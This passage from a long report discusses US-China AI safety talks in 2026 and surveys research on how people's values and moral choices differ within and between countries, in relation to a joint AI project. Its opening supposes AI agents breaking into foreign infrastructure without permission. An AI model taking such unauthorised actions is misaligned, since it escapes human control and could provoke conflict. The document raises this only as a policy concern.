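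The channel is meant to keep either government from mistaking an AI accident for a deliberate attack. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into Chinese infrastructure without anyone's permission. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that the break-in wasn't deliberate. Both governments would want to avoid a war over an accident, even if they agreed about little else. But they had not said publicly what counts as an incident. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, listed other questions for the November talks, such as how soon a government must report an incident, what it must share, and what happens if it doesn't.

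American officials did not claim that the talks rested on shared values. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, warned on 10 November that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide" and that the two countries' approaches would sometimes differ. In the same speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would commit them to sharing methods but leave each free to decide which models to release.

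After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's foreign ministry wrote more generally of keeping AI under human control and mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government explained which operations are "major", whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation, or how anyone would check. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the understanding has no stated way to verify compliance, and it is not a treaty.

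The leaders also disagreed about who should govern AI. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasted this with a July speech in which Xi called for AI to be a "symphony of international cooperation". It is hard to tell how much of this disagreement is about values, because a country that thinks it is ahead has an interest in avoiding international rules, and one that thinks it is behind has an interest in wider access.

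Meanwhile, the United States tightened its chip restrictions, moving in November to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) described reports that the latest restrictions had slowed some Chinese AI models. On 4 December, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused unnamed countries of creating a "technological iron curtain".

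In the race model, such restrictions could raise or lower the leader's safety level. If all capabilities are public, that level is the leader's lead divided by enmity, so a longer lead makes the leader more careful if enmity stays the same. But if the restrictions double both the lead and the enmity, the safety level doesn't change. A lead may also make talks easier for the country that has it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence that the US was ahead gave him more freedom to approve discussions with China, though Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

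Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the official dialogue, but it is unclear whether the November round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the confirmed date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as planned for that month. A News' report of 4 December covers the quarrel over chips but doesn't mention the meeting, which is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

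## How much do stated values differ between people and countries?

When American and Chinese officials negotiate about AI, they speak for about 1.7 billion people, who may not share their leaders' values. Researchers usually measure values by asking people about them. On most questions, people within a country differ much more than country averages do. But on a few questions, mainly about sex, family and authority, some countries differ greatly, and the gaps have grown since the 1980s.

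### How researchers measure values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely cited theory of values. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) sorts values into ten types by the goal each one serves. Benevolence is care for people one is close to, and universalism is concern for everyone and for nature. Self-direction is independent thought and action. Stimulation is excitement, hedonism is pleasure, achievement is success by society's standards, and power is wealth and control over others. Security is safety and stability, conformity is not breaking rules or upsetting people, and tradition is respect for the customs of one's culture or religion.

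Schwartz arranged the types in a circle: universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition and benevolence, which is next to universalism again. Neighbours on the circle are easy to pursue together, and opposites are hard to combine. Power is opposite universalism, for instance, because someone who wants to dominate others will find it hard to treat them as equals. These are conflicts within one person, so the circle doesn't show which people will get on.

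Schwartz's original questionnaire lists 56 or 57 values, such as equality and wealth, and asks people to rate each as a guiding principle in their own life, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). A later version describes imaginary people and asks how similar the respondent is to each, from 1 (very much like me) to 6 (not like me at all). *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) gives the example of someone who wants to be rich and "to have a lot of money and expensive things". *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values* (Schwartz, Melech and colleagues) reports that these less abstract portraits produced much the same pattern of neighbouring and opposing values among South African and Italian adults and among Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14.

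The World Values Survey has questioned about 450,000 people in 105 countries since 1981, according to *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024). It covers a wider range of subjects than Schwartz's questions do, including which qualities children should learn, whom people trust, and whether divorce or homosexuality can be justified. Many of its questions are about what other people may do, whereas Schwartz's are mostly about what matters in the respondent's own life. This difference matters for a joint project because a person who values tradition for themselves may not mind how others live, but someone who thinks divorce is never justifiable may want to stop others from divorcing.

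### A ranking most countries share

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, asked which of the ten value types people rate highest. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, then checked the results against samples of about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and 19,000 students from 54. In all three sets, benevolence ranked first on average, self-direction and universalism came next, and power ranked last.

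Most nations were close to this average. Among the 13 nations, the correlation between one nation's ratings and the average of the others was typically 0.92, where 1 means exactly the same pattern. It was 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. The ranking seems to appear early in life, since *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that children aged 7 to 11 in six countries already had it. However, all six countries were in Europe, North America or Oceania. Some of Schwartz and Bardi's own samples were also narrow. Their Chinese sample was 208 factory workers in Shanghai, and their South African sample was 249 white employees in the town of Midrand.

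The clearest exception was black African teachers and students, who rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little importance. The African student samples correlated on average only 0.73 with the worldwide ranking but 0.94 with one another, which suggests they shared a different ranking and weren't answering at random. Students in Fiji and the Philippines gave similar answers. Schwartz and Bardi warn that the data from six samples, including some in Nigeria and Uganda, were less reliable because people there did not clearly distinguish several value types.

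Groups can differ in their values even when their average ratings have a correlation above 0.9. The average ratings of teachers and students had a correlation of 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten value types. People who agree that benevolence is the most important value may also want to benefit different people.

### Most of the variation is within countries

A ranking of averages doesn't show how much individuals differ. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared the variation in values within and between countries in three datasets. The first covered about 42,000 students and teachers in 67 countries, the second a similar number of Europeans in 19 countries, and the third about 85,000 World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries, and concluded that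 culture does not determine people's values. Conformity was again the exception, the only type of value on which people seemed to agree within their country but differ from people in other countries.

*Individual, country and societal cluster differences on measures of personality, attitudes, values* estimates how much of the variation in people's answers on 38 scales is due to their country and region of the world rather than to differences between individuals. Country and region accounted for 11% on average. The respondents were 1,600 people taking an English-language test and 429 American college students. People who learn English to study abroad may differ less between countries than their compatriots do, so the figure for whole populations could be higher.

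Differences between countries' averages can be noticeable even if they account for only 11% of all variation. If those averages follow a bell curve, two countries picked at random will differ by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation here measures how far people's answers typically lie from their own country's average.

Hanel and colleagues translate such gaps into overlap, the share of one group's answers that the other group's answers match. If two groups both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and their averages are *d* standard deviations apart, then

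overlap = 2Φ(−*d*/2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The curves cross halfway between the two averages, and the overlap consists of the two tails that reach past that point. A gap of 0.2 leaves an overlap of about 92%, a gap of 0.5 leaves 80%, and a gap of 0.8, which psychologists usually call large, still leaves 69%. A gap of 0.4 leaves about 84%.

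Hanel and colleagues found almost exactly that. They used answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries to 22 measures of values, moral attitudes and trust, and compared every pair of countries on each measure. The average gap was 0.39 standard deviations and the average overlap 84%. They also grouped people in other ways, and countries turned out to differ more than any other kind of group:

| People grouped by | Average overlap | Subject with the least overlap | Lowest overlap between any two groups |
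|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97% | Wanting excitement | 90% |
| Income | 96% | Left–right politics | 79% |
| Education | 96% | Sexual and personal morality | 74% |
| Age | 96% | Wanting excitement | 65% |
| Religion | 91% | Domestic violence | 66% |
| Country | 84% | Sexual and personal morality | 6% |

The last row shows that an average can hide large differences between countries. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), the median answer about homosexuality, abortion and similar matters was about 1 in Pakistan and about 7 in the Netherlands and Sweden. On domestic violence, people in 28 countries typically gave the lowest possible answer, while the median in Rwanda was 4.7, which is still on the unjustifiable side of the scale.

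Hanel and colleagues call two groups more different than similar when their answers overlap by less than half and their medians are more than half the scale apart. Only 274 of 41,821 comparisons met that standard, all of them between countries. But despite such overall similarity, a joint project may still fail if two members agree on 21 subjects and are irreconcilable on one.

Comparing one question at a time also makes groups look more alike than comparing whole sets of values does. Suppose two countries differ by 0.4 standard deviations on each of ten values, and that people's answers on one value don't help predict their answers on another. The overlap is 84% for each value, but for all ten together the gap is 0.4 × √10 ≈ 1.26 standard deviations and the overlap is about 53%. Real answers are correlated, which would change the 53% figure. Even so, an 84% overlap on each question doesn't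 mean that 84% of people in one country have a counterpart in the other who agrees with them about everything.

### Are countries growing apart?

Hanel and colleagues looked at a single round of the World Values Survey. Jackson and Medvedev followed 76 countries through seven rounds between 1981 and 2022, using 40 questions that the survey had asked every time. They rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and measured each round's spread in country averages, which would shrink if values were converging.

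The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia, and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest round, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

Countries' values can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. *Cultures and Persons* describes earlier research in which support for individual freedom rose in almost every nation, fastest in the most advanced economies. Jackson and Medvedev found less change outside the West, with little in Asia and Africa on the questions where countries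 diverged most.

These results are compatible with the high average overlap. Across all 40 questions, the spread of national averages grew by only about 0.004 of the scale's length per round, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. Most of the change came from a few questions. Countries diverged fastest on sexual morality, the subject on which Hanel and colleagues found the widest gaps.

The divergence may also be slowing. In 33 countries with data for each decade, national values became more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s, but their distinctiveness did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. Neighbouring countries also grew more alike. The link between geographical closeness and similar values roughly doubled in strength over the seven rounds, though similar wealth remained a better predictor.

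Jackson and Medvedev weight every country equally, so Iceland would count as much as China. That suits a treaty in which every state has one vote. It is less useful for estimating how far apart two people picked at random from the world's population would be, since that depends much more on disagreement within the largest countries. They found that disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend.

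They found that internally divided countries, such as India and South Africa, tend to have average values close to the rest of the world's. A government that represented the average view of such a country might easily reach a deal with other governments but struggle to persuade many of its own citizens to accept it.

If countries drift apart on tolerance, cooperation may suffer, though the evidence for this is indirect. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* reports that a society's emphasis on tolerance is a better predictor of how cooperative it is than its emphasis on unselfishness. This finding is about cooperation within societies, and rival countries can cooperate without being alike, as their crews did on the International Space Station.

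### Measuring distance between whole populations

Brazil and Turkey have almost the same average score on a well-known scale of individualism, at 38 and 37, but Brazilians' beliefs vary more. To detect such differences, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, borrowed a measure of cultural distance from genetics. They treated each survey question as a gene and each answer as a variant of that gene.

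To see how the measure works, take a yes-or-no question and two countries of equal size. Let *H*g be the chance that two people picked from the same country give different answers, averaged over both countries, and *H*T the chance that two people picked from the combined population do. The distance is

*F* = (*H*T − *H*g)/*H*T.

If half the people in each country say yes to a question, *H*g and *H*T are both 0.5, and the distance is 0. If everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no, people never disagree with their compatriots and the distance is 1. If a third of one country and two thirds of the other say yes, *H*g is 4/9, *H*T is 1/2, and the distance is 0.11. The measure is closely related to the share of variation in answers that lies between countries. Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged it over many questions, using answers from about 170,000 people in 80 countries.

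The measure can distinguish a divided country from a moderate one with the same average, but only if researchers treat the answers as separate categories. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 10, half of one country answers 5 and half answers 6, while half of another answers 1 and half answers 10. Both countries average 5.5. If the answers are treated as categories, *H*g is 0.5 and *H*T is 0.75, which gives a distance of 0.33. For numerical answers, Muthukrishna and colleagues instead divide the variance between the countries' averages by the total variance, which gives a distance of 0 here.

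A small distance between two countries also doesn't show whether people within either one can live together. Two countries that are both evenly split over abortion have a distance of 0 on that question, but a project that included both countries would still include people on both sides of the dispute.

*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes a study by Handley and Mathew of four groups of herders in Kenya. The more distant two groups were on this measure, the less they cooperated. Four groups are too few to show whether the same is true of countries, and conflict over pasture may have made neighbouring groups more distant, rather than the other way round.

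### Does every society think cooperation is good?

Anthropologists have recorded what whole societies praise and blame, often in places no pollster has visited. In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse used these accounts to test a theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property.

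Curry and his colleagues took passages about ethics from more than 600 sources on 60 societies. For each passage that described one of the seven behaviours, they recorded whether the people concerned thought it good or bad. The behaviour was judged good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody. Curry concluded in a World Economic Forum article (2019) that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code."

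Reading passages by hand is slow, so to extend the work to 256 societies, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, listed words associated with each of the seven behaviours and used a computer program to count them. They checked the program's results against the earlier hand coding. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most societies and in every region of the world, with minor differences between regions and between ways of life such as farming and herding.

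The texts may not represent the societies fairly. *Gods are watching and so what?* lists weaknesses of databases built from ethnographies, including missing information, an unrepresentative choice of societies, and outdated categories. An anthropologist also records what some members of a society told a visitor, and may not hear from those who disagreed. Word counts can show that people talked about loyalty without showing what it required of them.

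The seven behaviours leave out much of what people disagree about. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* argues that the theory neglects disgust and the wish for purity. Both are closely tied to sexual morality, where surveys find the largest differences between countries. A study of only cooperative behaviour will therefore tend to find more agreement than one covering all of morality.

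Some of the seven can also set groups against each other. If every society praises people who help their own group and fight bravely for it, two societies can share a moral code and go to war because of it. Cooperation within a group is evidence that people know how to work together, but a joint project between groups needs people to cooperate with outsiders.

### Do the answers mean the same thing everywhere?

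All the survey comparisons depend on the same answer meaning the same thing in different countries. Translation is the most obvious difficulty. Schwartz and Bardi's researchers used back-translation, in which one person translates the questionnaire and another translates it back so that the result can be compared with the original. They had versions in 39 languages, and argued that a ranking that persisted across so many changes of wording was unlikely to depend on the exact words. They also split the questions at random into two halves many times, and found that both halves gave similar rankings.

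People also use rating scales differently. Suppose Ana rates three values 7, 6 and 5, and Ben rates the same three 5, 4 and 3. Ben may care less about all three, or he may just avoid high numbers. Researchers often correct for this by subtracting averages. Schwartz and Bardi, for instance, shifted each sample's ratings so that all samples had the same overall average. Doing this for Ana and Ben would make their answers identical. It would remove any difference in how they use the scale, but also any real difference in how strongly they care. That would matter for CEV, which takes account of how strongly people feel.

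People sometimes answer survey questions by comparing themselves with their neighbours. A woman who prays daily in a village where everyone prays five times a day may call herself not very religious, while a man who prays once a week in a secular city may call himself devout. Surveys would then understate the difference between the two places. Fischer and Schwartz tested whether such comparisons, or differences in how people use rating scales, could explain their results, and concluded that neither could. Questions about specific acts, such as whether divorce is justifiable, probably suffer less from this problem because people can answer them without comparing themselves with anyone.

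People may also give the answer they think they should. Schwartz and Bardi point out that the values people report are related to how they vote, what they buy and which careers they choose, which would be surprising if the answers were only lip service. In Finland and Israel, people more inclined to present themselves favourably did not rate values as more important. Still, a link with behaviour shows only that the answers contain some truth, not that everyone who rates equality highly would accept less so that others could have more.

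Statisticians use the term measurement invariance for the property that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. A simple model of an answer is

answer = *a* + *b* × value + error.

To compare how a value relates to other things in two countries, researchers need *b* to be the same in both. To compare the countries' averages, they need *a* to be the same as well. Suppose two populations care equally about obedience, but in one language the word suggests servility, so people rate it a point lower. A researcher who ignored this would mistake the difference in *a* for a difference in values. If a survey asks several questions about the same value, researchers can check whether the gap between countries is similar for each question and suspect any that stands out. They can't detect the problem this way if the wording shifts the answers to every question by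 the same amount.

In 2016 the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods ran such tests on the best-known scales from the World Values Survey, including Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values, which combines questions about personal freedom, equality and having a say. They concluded that the scales were comparable only among a small group of rich democracies. Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who had led the survey for decades, replied that year that the tests rested on a misunderstanding. The tests treat the questions as symptoms of one underlying attitude, so answers to them should rise and fall together in every country. Welzel and Inglehart regard the index as a sum of separate parts, just as a cost-of-living index can add rent and bread together even if their prices don't move together. They also argued that countries' scores are strongly related to other things, such as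 how democratic a country is, which would be hard to explain if the scores meant nothing.

Their reply defends the index well as a way to predict how countries differ, but it is less helpful for comparing what people want. A Nigerian and a Swede could get the same score if one accepted divorce but rejected equality for women and the other did the reverse. To judge whether those two could agree on rules for an AI, we would need their answers to each question. But when a survey asks only one question on a subject, nobody can tell whether answers differ because of the question's wording or because of people's values.

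The finding that countries have diverged is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem. If a word is misleading in Hong Kong in the same way every year, it will distort the measured gap between Hong Kong and Canada but won't make the gap grow. Changes in what people are willing to admit could still make it grow. Some of the reported rise in tolerance in Western countries may come from people who still disapprove of homosexuality but no longer tell interviewers.

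### What high overlap can hide

Even if their answers were perfectly comparable, surveys might miss the people who matter most to a joint project. Suppose two countries have identical values except that 1% of people in one of them want others to suffer. Their values overlap by 99%. If that 1% gave the opposite answer from everyone else on a six-point scale, they would move their country's average by at most 0.05 points. Yet a group this size could ruin a bargain under the random-dictator rule that Cederborg criticised. A national sample of about 1,400 people, typical of the World Values Survey, would contain only about 14 of them. Some would lie about their wishes, and a few other respondents would give shocking answers by mistake or as a joke.

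Two groups with a small gap between their averages can also differ greatly at the extremes. If a trait follows bell curves that are 0.8 standard deviations apart in the two groups, the curves overlap by 69%. But people more than 3 standard deviations above the lower group's average are about ten times as common in the higher group. If the trait is a wish to punish unbelievers, those few people may affect whether the groups can live together more than everyone in the overlap does.

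People who agree on abstract values can still disagree about what those values require. Schwartz and Bardi acknowledge that their questionnaire asks people to judge values out of context, and a value may require different things in different situations. Two people may both rate benevolence above every other value, even though one thinks a doctor should help a dying patient end their life and the other thinks the doctor should refuse. Their answers to a values survey could be the same, but they would give opposite instructions to an AI that ran a hospital.

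## What do people's choices show about conflict and cooperation between them?

People who give the same answers to a values survey may still disagree about what to do, and researchers can uncover such disagreements by making them choose. People can rate honesty, loyalty and mercy as equally important on a questionnaire, but they can't save both groups when they have to decide which one will die. Choices can also carry a cost, and it is easier to say that one cares about strangers than to give one of them half an hour's wages. Few experiments have both advantages, because dilemmas about life and death cost the chooser nothing and games with real money usually involve small sums.

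### Whom should a self-driving car save?

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Visitors to a website chose whether the car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in features such as age, sex, number, social status and whether they were crossing the road legally. The website varied these features at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

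Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When a dilemma set young against old, people saved the young about three times in four, a difference in probability of 0.49. Nearly 500,000 visitors also answered questions about themselves. When the researchers divided these visitors by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion, the groups never leaned in opposite directions. For example, men and women both preferred to save women, though women did so more strongly.

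Countries fell into three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consisted mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for saving the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. People in countries with weak legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. In countries with large gaps between rich and poor, people were more inclined to save high-status characters.

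These clusters show which countries resemble each other, but not how serious their disagreements are. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled each preference so that countries varied equally on all nine. A preference on which countries nearly agreed therefore counted as much as one on which they differed widely. The visitors were also volunteers, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the visitors' choices as definitive evidence of what a society wants.

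Even a preference that most people share may not be acceptable as a rule. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, but the website's visitors clearly wanted them to. The researchers expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child in such a dilemma, though they don't conclude that the commission should defer to public opinion.

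### Killing one person to save five

The same website offered three versions of the trolley problem, an older thought experiment about a runaway rail car that will kill five workers. In Switch, a bystander can divert the car to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the bystander can push a large man in front of the car, and his body will stop it. In Loop, the bystander can divert the car to a track where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five. The death is then a means of saving them, as in Footbridge, but the bystander doesn't have to push anyone.

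*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to three trolley problems. In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice one person to save five in Switch (81% on average across countries), less willing in Loop (72%), and least willing in Footbridge (51%). Because the order was the same everywhere, the researchers suspect that it comes from basic features of human thinking rather than local norms.

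People can share this order and still disagree about what to do. In a country where 51% would push the man, two people picked at random will disagree about half the time. Even with an 81% majority, as in Switch, they will disagree about 31% of the time (2 × 0.81 × 0.19). An AI that had to act in such cases would therefore need a way to settle disagreements within countries as well as between them.

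People in China and Japan were less willing overall to sacrifice someone than people in the United States. Willingness was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67. Earlier experiments had found that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person for five, and Awad and colleagues suggest that being distrusted does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If they are right, some of the difference between countries reflects what people can say or think without damaging their relationships, and it might shrink if their circumstances changed.

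In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) found more direct evidence that other people's opinions matter. They asked small samples of English and Chinese people how likely they would be to sacrifice one person to save five, and how many people out of 100 would find this morally acceptable. Both groups rated their own likelihood of acting lower than the percentage of people they expected to approve, and the gap was larger among the Chinese participants. Jiang and Harvey conclude that the Chinese participants were more influenced by what they expected others to think.

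In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) examined why people object to pushing the man. They repeated a 2009 American experiment with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They used separate scenarios to test whether it matters that the killer uses physical force and that the death is a means to saving the others. Participants rated how acceptable the killing was on a scale from 1 to 9.

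Physical force lowered the ratings in all three clusters of countries, by 0.6 points in the Western cluster, 0.9 in the Eastern and 1.1 in the Southern. Force made a bigger difference in the Western cluster when the death was also a means to saving the others, but the evidence for this was inconclusive in the other two clusters. The researchers had expected people in collectivist cultures to react more strongly to force and intention, but they found no strong link. They excluded 80.6% of participants from the main analysis, many because they had seen such dilemmas before. Force still lowered ratings in every cluster when the researchers included participants familiar with the dilemmas.

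Internet samples also leave out many people. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their trolley participants were young, college-educated men. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an exception, a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good over a rule against harm.

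One objection to all of these dilemma studies is that choices about crashes and rail cars reveal little about people's values in general. The dilemmas don't involve religion, liberty or sexual morality, where surveys find the widest gaps between countries. They also leave out uncertainty, although an AI would rarely know exactly who will die. Participants have nothing to gain from the outcomes they choose, so the dilemmas are a fairly clean test of conflicts of value, but they don't test the conflicts of interest that joint projects also face.

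A more basic weakness of forced choices as evidence about compatibility is that they don't show how much people mind losing. Someone who slightly prefers that cars save the young makes the same choice as someone who would never share a road with a car that didn't, even though the first person could accept almost any common rule and the second only one. Different countries could also give their cars different rules, but a single AI that settles the world's future could not follow every country's preferences at once.

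### Sharing money with strangers

Economic games let researchers observe how people treat others when generosity costs them money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another. If the second player accepts, they split it that way. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

In 2001 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported results of the game from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, who played for sums that were large by local standards. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders almost never refused a low offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half, perhaps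 because accepting a large gift there creates a debt. People made more equal offers in societies where they traded in markets and worked with others outside the family.

People who reject an offer would rather have nothing than a deal they consider unfair. In the earlier example, A and B each expected 0.3 from a race, so A might think that B would accept 35% of the resources. But B might refuse and race if it thought that anything less than half was unfair. The split would then be worth less to B than a race, because *u*ᴮ has to include B's dislike of being cheated. B's idea of a fair offer may come from customs that A doesn't know.

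The Global Preference Survey covered many more people but used no real money. The economist Armin Falk and colleagues published it in 2018, with answers from about 80,000 people in 76 countries. It measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism and returning favours partly through hypothetical choices. For altruism, interviewers asked how much of an unexpected windfall people would give to a good cause. The survey measured trust and the wish for revenge only through people's descriptions of themselves. The researchers had picked questions whose answers predicted choices with real money among German students, which is some reassurance, though the questions may work less well elsewhere. Differences between countries accounted for less than 15% of the variation in each preference, similar to what surveys of values find.

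### Do people favour their compatriots?

Even generous people may be less generous to foreigners. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, tested this with 18,411 people and a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each start with 10 units of money. Each decides how many units to give to the other, and the researchers double whatever a player gives. Someone who gives *x* units and receives a gift of *y* units, doubled, ends up with

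10 − *x* + 2*y*.

| | The other player gives nothing | The other player gives 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **You give nothing** | 10 each | 30 for you, 0 for the other |
| **You give 10** | 0 for you, 30 for the other | 20 each |

Each unit you give away leaves you one unit poorer, whatever the other player does. But if both players keep all their units for this reason, they finish with 10 each instead of 20. Rivals tempted to cut corners on safety in an AI race face a similar problem.

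Each participant made 12 decisions, each with a different partner. Some partners were from the participant's own country, some were from another country, and some had no stated nationality. On average, people gave away 41% of their money, with country averages ranging from 34% in Japan to 49% in Bolivia. If two players both gave 41%, each would finish with about 14 units.

People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. It was small, averaging 0.22 standard deviations, with 0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China. Only about 1% of the variation in favouritism was between countries, calculated by squaring the standard deviations that Romano and colleagues report (1.25 within countries and 0.13 between them). Favouritism didn't depend on the rule of law, religion or how culturally distant two countries were.

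Participants seemed to want to help compatriots more than they wanted to hurt foreigners, although Romano and colleagues note that the game is a poor test of the wish to hurt, since the worst anyone can do is give nothing. Participants favoured compatriots about as much whether or not they expected the researchers to publish their choices online under a pseudonym. Beliefs seem to explain part of this favouritism, since people expected compatriots to give more, and those who expected this favoured compatriots more. If the expectation is wrong, working with foreigners might correct it without changing anyone's values.

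Most participants played for imaginary money, with each unit representing two and a half minutes' earnings at their country's average wage. In Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group real money and found no significant difference in cooperation or favouritism between paid and unpaid participants. But the whole stake was worth only 25 minutes' wages, and people might treat foreigners differently if they had more to lose.

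A project might look for members who favour compatriots less. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, studied people in the United States, China and four other Asian societies. They sorted participants by "global consciousness", which combines identifying with all humanity, openness to other cultures and a willingness to learn from them. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, played for small real payments, high scorers gave 59% of their money to compatriots and 56% to foreigners, while low scorers gave 51% and 45%. High scorers' favouritism toward compatriots was therefore about three percentage points smaller, and Liu and colleagues describe such effects as small.

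Even those with low scores gave foreigners almost half their money. This suggests that many people's enmity, in the race model described earlier, is below 1, meaning that they put some value on a rival's success. But negotiators may behave differently from the people in these games, because their job is to favour their compatriots, and one who gave away 45% of a country's advantage would soon be dismissed.

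### Destroying other people's money

None of these games lets players pay to make someone worse off without provocation. Such spite matters for a joint project because under some rules a few people who want others to suffer can demand nearly everything, as an earlier section explained.

In *The pleasure of being nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) designed the "joy-of-destruction" game to test whether people harm others when they gain nothing from it. Two players each receive some money, then simultaneously decide how much of the other's money to destroy. In one version, the experimenters also destroyed some money at random, so victims couldn't tell whether the other player was to blame. Players in that version destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. The 2008 working paper of the same title reports that players rarely destroyed money when victims could tell what had happened, and attributes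 the destruction to a "visceral pleasure".

Players destroyed money in 40% of decisions, which doesn't mean that 40% of people are spiteful. The figure would be the same if 40% of players destroyed money every time or if every player did so 40% of the time. Because people played repeatedly, some may also have destroyed money in revenge for a loss they blamed on their partner.

Later experiments have also found destruction, at different rates. *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, a supplement to two reviews of such experiments, combines 79 results from joy-of-destruction games and reports an average destruction rate of 29%. The rate was 15% in money-burning games, a related type, and 5% in social dilemmas. Results from joy-of-destruction games varied far more than chance would explain, so the details of an experiment seem to matter a lot.

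People's willingness to harm each other may depend on whether they feel responsible. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), players could pay to destroy another player's money. They played only once, so they had nothing to avenge and no retaliation to fear. Players destroyed the money significantly more often when there was a chance that the other player would lose it anyway. That chance gave them no strategic reason to destroy it, but it may have made them feel less guilty.

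People will sometimes pay a good deal to destroy other people's money. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) describes an experiment in which most participants gave up some of their own money to burn other people's. When burning became more expensive, they usually cut back proportionally less than the price rose, so they spent more on it in total.

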